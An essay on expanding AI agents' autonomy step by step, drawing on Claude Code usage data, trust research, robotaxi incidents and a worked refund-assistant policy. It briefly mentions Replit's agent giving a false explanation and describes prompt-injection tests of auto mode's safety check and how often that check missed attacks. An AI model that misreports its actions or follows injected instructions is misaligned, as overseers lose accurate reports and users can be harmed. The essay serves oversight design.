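Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured reliance from records of how people used Claude Code. At that time, the program asked for approval before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

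Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks users move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves each step has little reason to interrupt.

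But the same figures could appear even if nobody's behaviour changed. Suppose 100 people start using the program, and 20 of them approve everything automatically while 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users stop using it and everyone else stays, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%. The study compares people with different amounts of experience, so it can't rule this out. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would help show whether individuals change.

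Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. New users may need time to change the default settings, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The study didn't count the mistakes that users failed to stop. In Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands, testers missed most of the dangerous ones.

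Anthropic's internal figures are somewhat better evidence because they include whether tasks succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well.

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. This may be true of programming, where users can run the code and see whether it works. The company acknowledges that the shift to more autonomy may be slower in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in its sample, and customer service for only a few percent.

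### Trust after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments on how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Participants saw forecasts from an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their reward. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it over a person who forecast worse, even if they had seen the algorithm outperform the person.

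Later research has found that people are often willing to take a program's advice, especially if they haven't seen it fail. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, a preregistered experiment, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. They didn't systematically favour the human answers. This weakens the idea that people generally dislike algorithms, but it doesn't contradict the 2015 result, which was about choosing a forecaster after watching it work.

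The timing of a mistake also affects trust, though experimental results seem to conflict on how. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with at most one misclassified by the AI. Participants then rated their trust out of 5, averaging 2.72 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. Timing had a clear effect when participants imagined working in military security, but not when they imagined moderating social media.

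*When Algorithms Err* (2023) found almost the reverse. An early mistake greatly reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, and the effect lasted, while a late mistake had a smaller and temporary effect. The two results may be compatible, because Freel and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the last image, so people who had just seen a mistake had no time to recover from it. A student experiment from the Berlin University Alliance found that stated trust was higher after an early mistake than after a late one, but how closely people followed the advice did not differ significantly.

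The shop's satisfaction survey has the same weakness as a rating given straight after the last image. If a conversation goes badly for five minutes and ends well, the customer may still rate it highly. The shop should also check whether people who got a wrong answer use the assistant again the following month.

A second failure may damage trust more than the first. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot on construction-style tasks. After one failure, 90% were willing to let it try again, but after two, only 63% were. If the assistant misunderstands a customer twice, it should offer a clerk's help instead of trying a third time.

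### Apologies and corrections

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot apologies. The 162 participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake to routine or purely sympathetic ones, but they sometimes preferred sympathy when the mistake involved bias.

An apology can be popular with customers without being useful. If the assistant gives a polished explanation and then makes the same mistake the next day, the apology has made customers trust the assistant too much. The explanation may also be false, as it was when Replit's agent said a rollback wouldn't work. The shop should base any explanation on its logs, fix the problem and tell the customer what has changed.

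Even a real improvement may not restore trust. Velloso and Goncalves (2024) point out that people may not recognise an improvement if they can't judge whether the AI is right. The shop could help by showing the courier's tracking record beside each delivery estimate, so that customers can check the estimate themselves.

Showing people that a safeguard has caught a mistake may not reassure them. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) tested this with a human adviser who was choosing courses for a schedule. An AI assistant helped correct every mistake before the schedule was final. People still trusted the adviser less after a mistake, and the visible correction brought no matching gain in trust. The shop should still correct mistakes openly, because its aim is for customers to know how reliable the assistant is, even if they then trust it less.

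### Does success on easy tasks carry over?

Reliability on low-risk tasks is, for several reasons, weak evidence that a system can be trusted with riskier ones, yet this is the central inference behind releasing low-risk features first. Suppose the assistant has answered ten million questions about delivery, 99.9% of them correctly, and the manager argues that it can therefore be trusted with refunds.

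One is that the errors differ. A wrong delivery date usually causes some annoyance, while a wrong refund loses money, so the same error rate can be fine for one task and unacceptable for the other. Refunds also take more steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives a simple formula for a task with *n* steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*:

**chance that every step succeeds = pⁿ**

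A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. If answering a delivery question takes one step and processing a refund takes five, an assistant with 98% accuracy per step would answer 98% of the questions correctly but process only about 90% of the refunds correctly.

The paper treats this formula as an upper bound because errors are often correlated, but correlation can also raise the success rate. If the same 5% of requests fail at every step because their photographs are unreadable, the other 95% succeed from start to finish. The formula is a useful warning about long tasks, but the shop still has to measure how often whole refunds succeed.

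The inputs also differ. Delivery questions mostly require finding a date on a page, while refunds involve blurred photographs, disputed parcels and customers who describe the same damage in different ways. Ten million delivery questions might not include any cases like these.

The difference in incentives is probably the most important. Nobody gains much by tricking the assistant into giving a wrong delivery date, but a thief can get £60 by tricking it into paying a refund. Suppose one altered photograph in 1,000 fools the assistant. With honest customers that would be a low error rate, but a thief can try 1,000 photographs, find the one that works and share it. The assistant could then be wrong nearly every time somebody uses that photograph.

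The manager has less reason to promote an AI assistant for doing small tasks well than to promote a clerk for it. A clerk who is careful with small tasks will probably be careful with larger ones, but people have much less experience of how AI abilities go together than of how human abilities do. The assistant's failures are also more informative than its successes. If it often misreads a delivery page, it isn't ready to judge refunds, but reading the page perfectly doesn't show that it is ready.

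The best evidence on whether the assistant can issue refunds by itself comes from the period when clerks still approve each payment. During that period, the shop can record what the assistant would have done alone. It has to judge these original proposals, not the final decisions. If the assistant is wrong in 4% of cases and clerks correct half of those errors, customers see an error rate of 2%. A manager who relied on the 2% figure and ended the checks would see the rate double to 4%.

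Even this evidence is incomplete, because thieves may not seriously try to cheat the refund tool until they learn that nobody checks it. The shop should therefore pay testers to attack the tool before raising its autonomy level.

### Two robotaxi companies

Waymo and Cruise, which both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had to decide how far success in one setting justified moving to another. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and started carrying selected members of the public near Phoenix in 2017. It opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Waymo's employees tried motorway trips before the company began offering them to the public in November 2025.

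In 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began offering the public driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. On August 10, 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its active fleet at the state's request.

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Millions of miles of ordinary driving had provided almost no evidence about what the car would do with a person underneath it.

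When Cruise employees met officials the next day, they tried to show a video of the whole event but didn't explain that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

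One collision can't show that Cruise expanded too quickly, since Waymo might also have handled such a rare event badly. The incomplete disclosure is a clearer failure, because regulators who let a company expand step by step rely on it to report what goes wrong at each step.

Waymo has a much better record. Its researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is large.

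A good average hid problems in particular situations. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after a software update meant to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software in December. That month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars were left blocking the road. The shop could have the same problem if a faulty batch of kettles sends thousands of uncertain cases to its clerks in one morning. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation.

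### Autonomy that an agent can earn and lose

A consensus report from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 says that agents should earn autonomy by showing that they are reliable, not receive it by default. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and universities. They recommend relaxing approval requirements as evidence of reliability accumulates, considering how risky and reversible each action is, and reassessing the agent while it operates. They acknowledge that rules for granting and adjusting autonomy have not kept up with practice.

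*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) turns this principle into a procedure. An agent has a separate autonomy level for each skill, so doing well at one doesn't raise its level at another. A level rises only if there is evidence that the agent is competent at that skill and a person authorises the change. If quality falls, the system lowers the level automatically. Requiring a person's approval only for increases makes sense because a delayed increase is usually an inconvenience, while a delayed reduction lets mistakes continue.

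*Soei* (2026) proposes what evidence a coding agent should need for each level of autonomy. An agent that only suggests code needs none, while one that merges and deploys code unattended needs, among other things, a signed record of where each piece of work came from and a log that people can replay. An agent can also drop to a lower level if a new model makes more unverified claims. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend stricter reliability requirements as agents gain autonomy, and note that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable.

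*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) finds that current evidence supports using agents that analyse satellite images during disasters only as assistants, for example to find images and draft flood maps for an analyst to edit. Completing a task doesn't show that the map is correct, and no shadow-mode study of such an agent had been published.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues against relying on earned autonomy alone. A good record can help predict whether an agent will misuse its permissions, but it doesn't limit the damage if that prediction is wrong. The paper therefore recommends a fixed ceiling on an agent's permissions, however good its record. Making permissions expire doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can earn them back by behaving as it did before.

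The ceiling also has to cover combinations of permitted actions. The shop caps each refund at £60, but a customer who gets refunds on ten orders can still take £600. A limit on each customer's total refunds would prevent this, and it would apply however well the assistant had performed.

### From preview to default in Claude Code

Anthropic widened the use of auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approval, over about seven months.

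| Date in 2026 | Who got auto mode | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| March | Team customers who turned it on, with business and API users to follow | Anthropic recommended isolated environments |
| August 14 | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, by default | Users could choose another mode, and large businesses still had to opt in |
| Late October | New sessions in most other Claude apps on those plans, by default | Administrators of large businesses would get notice before their default changed |

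Anthropic gave Claude Code more autonomy in stages and gathered evidence along the way. At the preview stage, the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the check could allow risky actions if the user's intentions were unclear or if it had too little information about the user's systems. By August, Anthropic had run tests and studied real sessions.

Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. Testers tried each attack ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%, but they were repeats of 72 attacks, so the upper bound for a new attack is closer to 4%. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the test is better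 evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the added check helps.

The safety lab Apollo Research gave the check a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing.

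Turning on auto mode by default gave only some users' agents more freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission checks bypassed, so auto mode would make those sessions more restricted. Users who had read every prompt carefully had less control under the new default. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code automatically gives the agent slightly less autonomy by going back to asking the user for permission.

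The October extension raises the transfer problem again. Anthropic says it used what it had learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. Users of other apps may not be programmers, and they might ask Claude to handle email or documents, where mistakes look different. Evidence from those apps would strengthen the case for the extension.

### When the shop's assistant may do more

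The shop should start with a narrow group of refunds. Suppose 300 customers a day ask for refunds of up to £20 because a parcel never arrived, and the courier's records confirm the loss. The assistant currently prepares these refunds for approval. The shop is considering letting it pay them and report afterwards, with the two-hour hold still in place.

It should do so only if all of these conditions hold:

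- In 2,000 such requests, chosen at random over three months that include a sale, at most 12 of the assistant's original proposals were wrong payments, and at most 1% of valid requests led to a refusal.
- Paid testers have spent two weeks trying to get false refunds and found no trick that works repeatedly.
- Staff find at least 80% of planted wrong payments before the hold ends.
- Staff have tried the off switch in the past month, and customers can reach a clerk to appeal.
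- The heads of fraud and complaints both approve the change in writing.

Customer satisfaction and the clerks' approval rate aren't on this list. Both are worth watching, but customers can be happy with wrong payments, and clerks can approve them without looking. The assistant's record on delivery questions doesn't count either.

The ceiling remains after the promotion. These refunds get their own daily cap of £6,000, and no customer can receive more than three a year without a clerk's approval. If every payment on a given day were wrong and nobody noticed, the shop would lose at most £6,000.

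The rules for lowering autonomy should be simpler, because the software has to apply them without a meeting:

| What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Three or more wrong payments in a daily random sample of 100 | Requires approval for these refunds again |
| A payment above the price of the order, or a leak of another customer's data | Stops all refunds and order lookups |
| A new model | Requires approval for that version's refunds until it has passed the same conditions |
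| Nobody checks the daily sample | Requires approval from the next morning |
| Staff find fewer than half of the planted errors | Halves the daily cap |

The last rule lowers the cap because sending more cases to clerks who miss most errors would do little good.

If the true error rate is 0.5%, three errors in 100 will occur by chance and cause a false alarm about once every ten weeks. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule will detect it on the first day 58% of the time and within three days about 93% of the time. A false alarm makes some customers wait longer for £20, but that delay is worth accepting to catch a real problem early.

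The shop also needs enough clerks to go back to approving every refund if the assistant loses its permission to issue them alone. Approving 300 refunds takes ten hours a day, while checking a sample of 100 takes a little over three. If the manager gives the spare hours to another department, nobody will be free to approve refunds, and the shop will be under strong pressure to restore the assistant's permission too soon. For the first six months, the shop should use the spare hours for work the clerks can leave at a day's notice.
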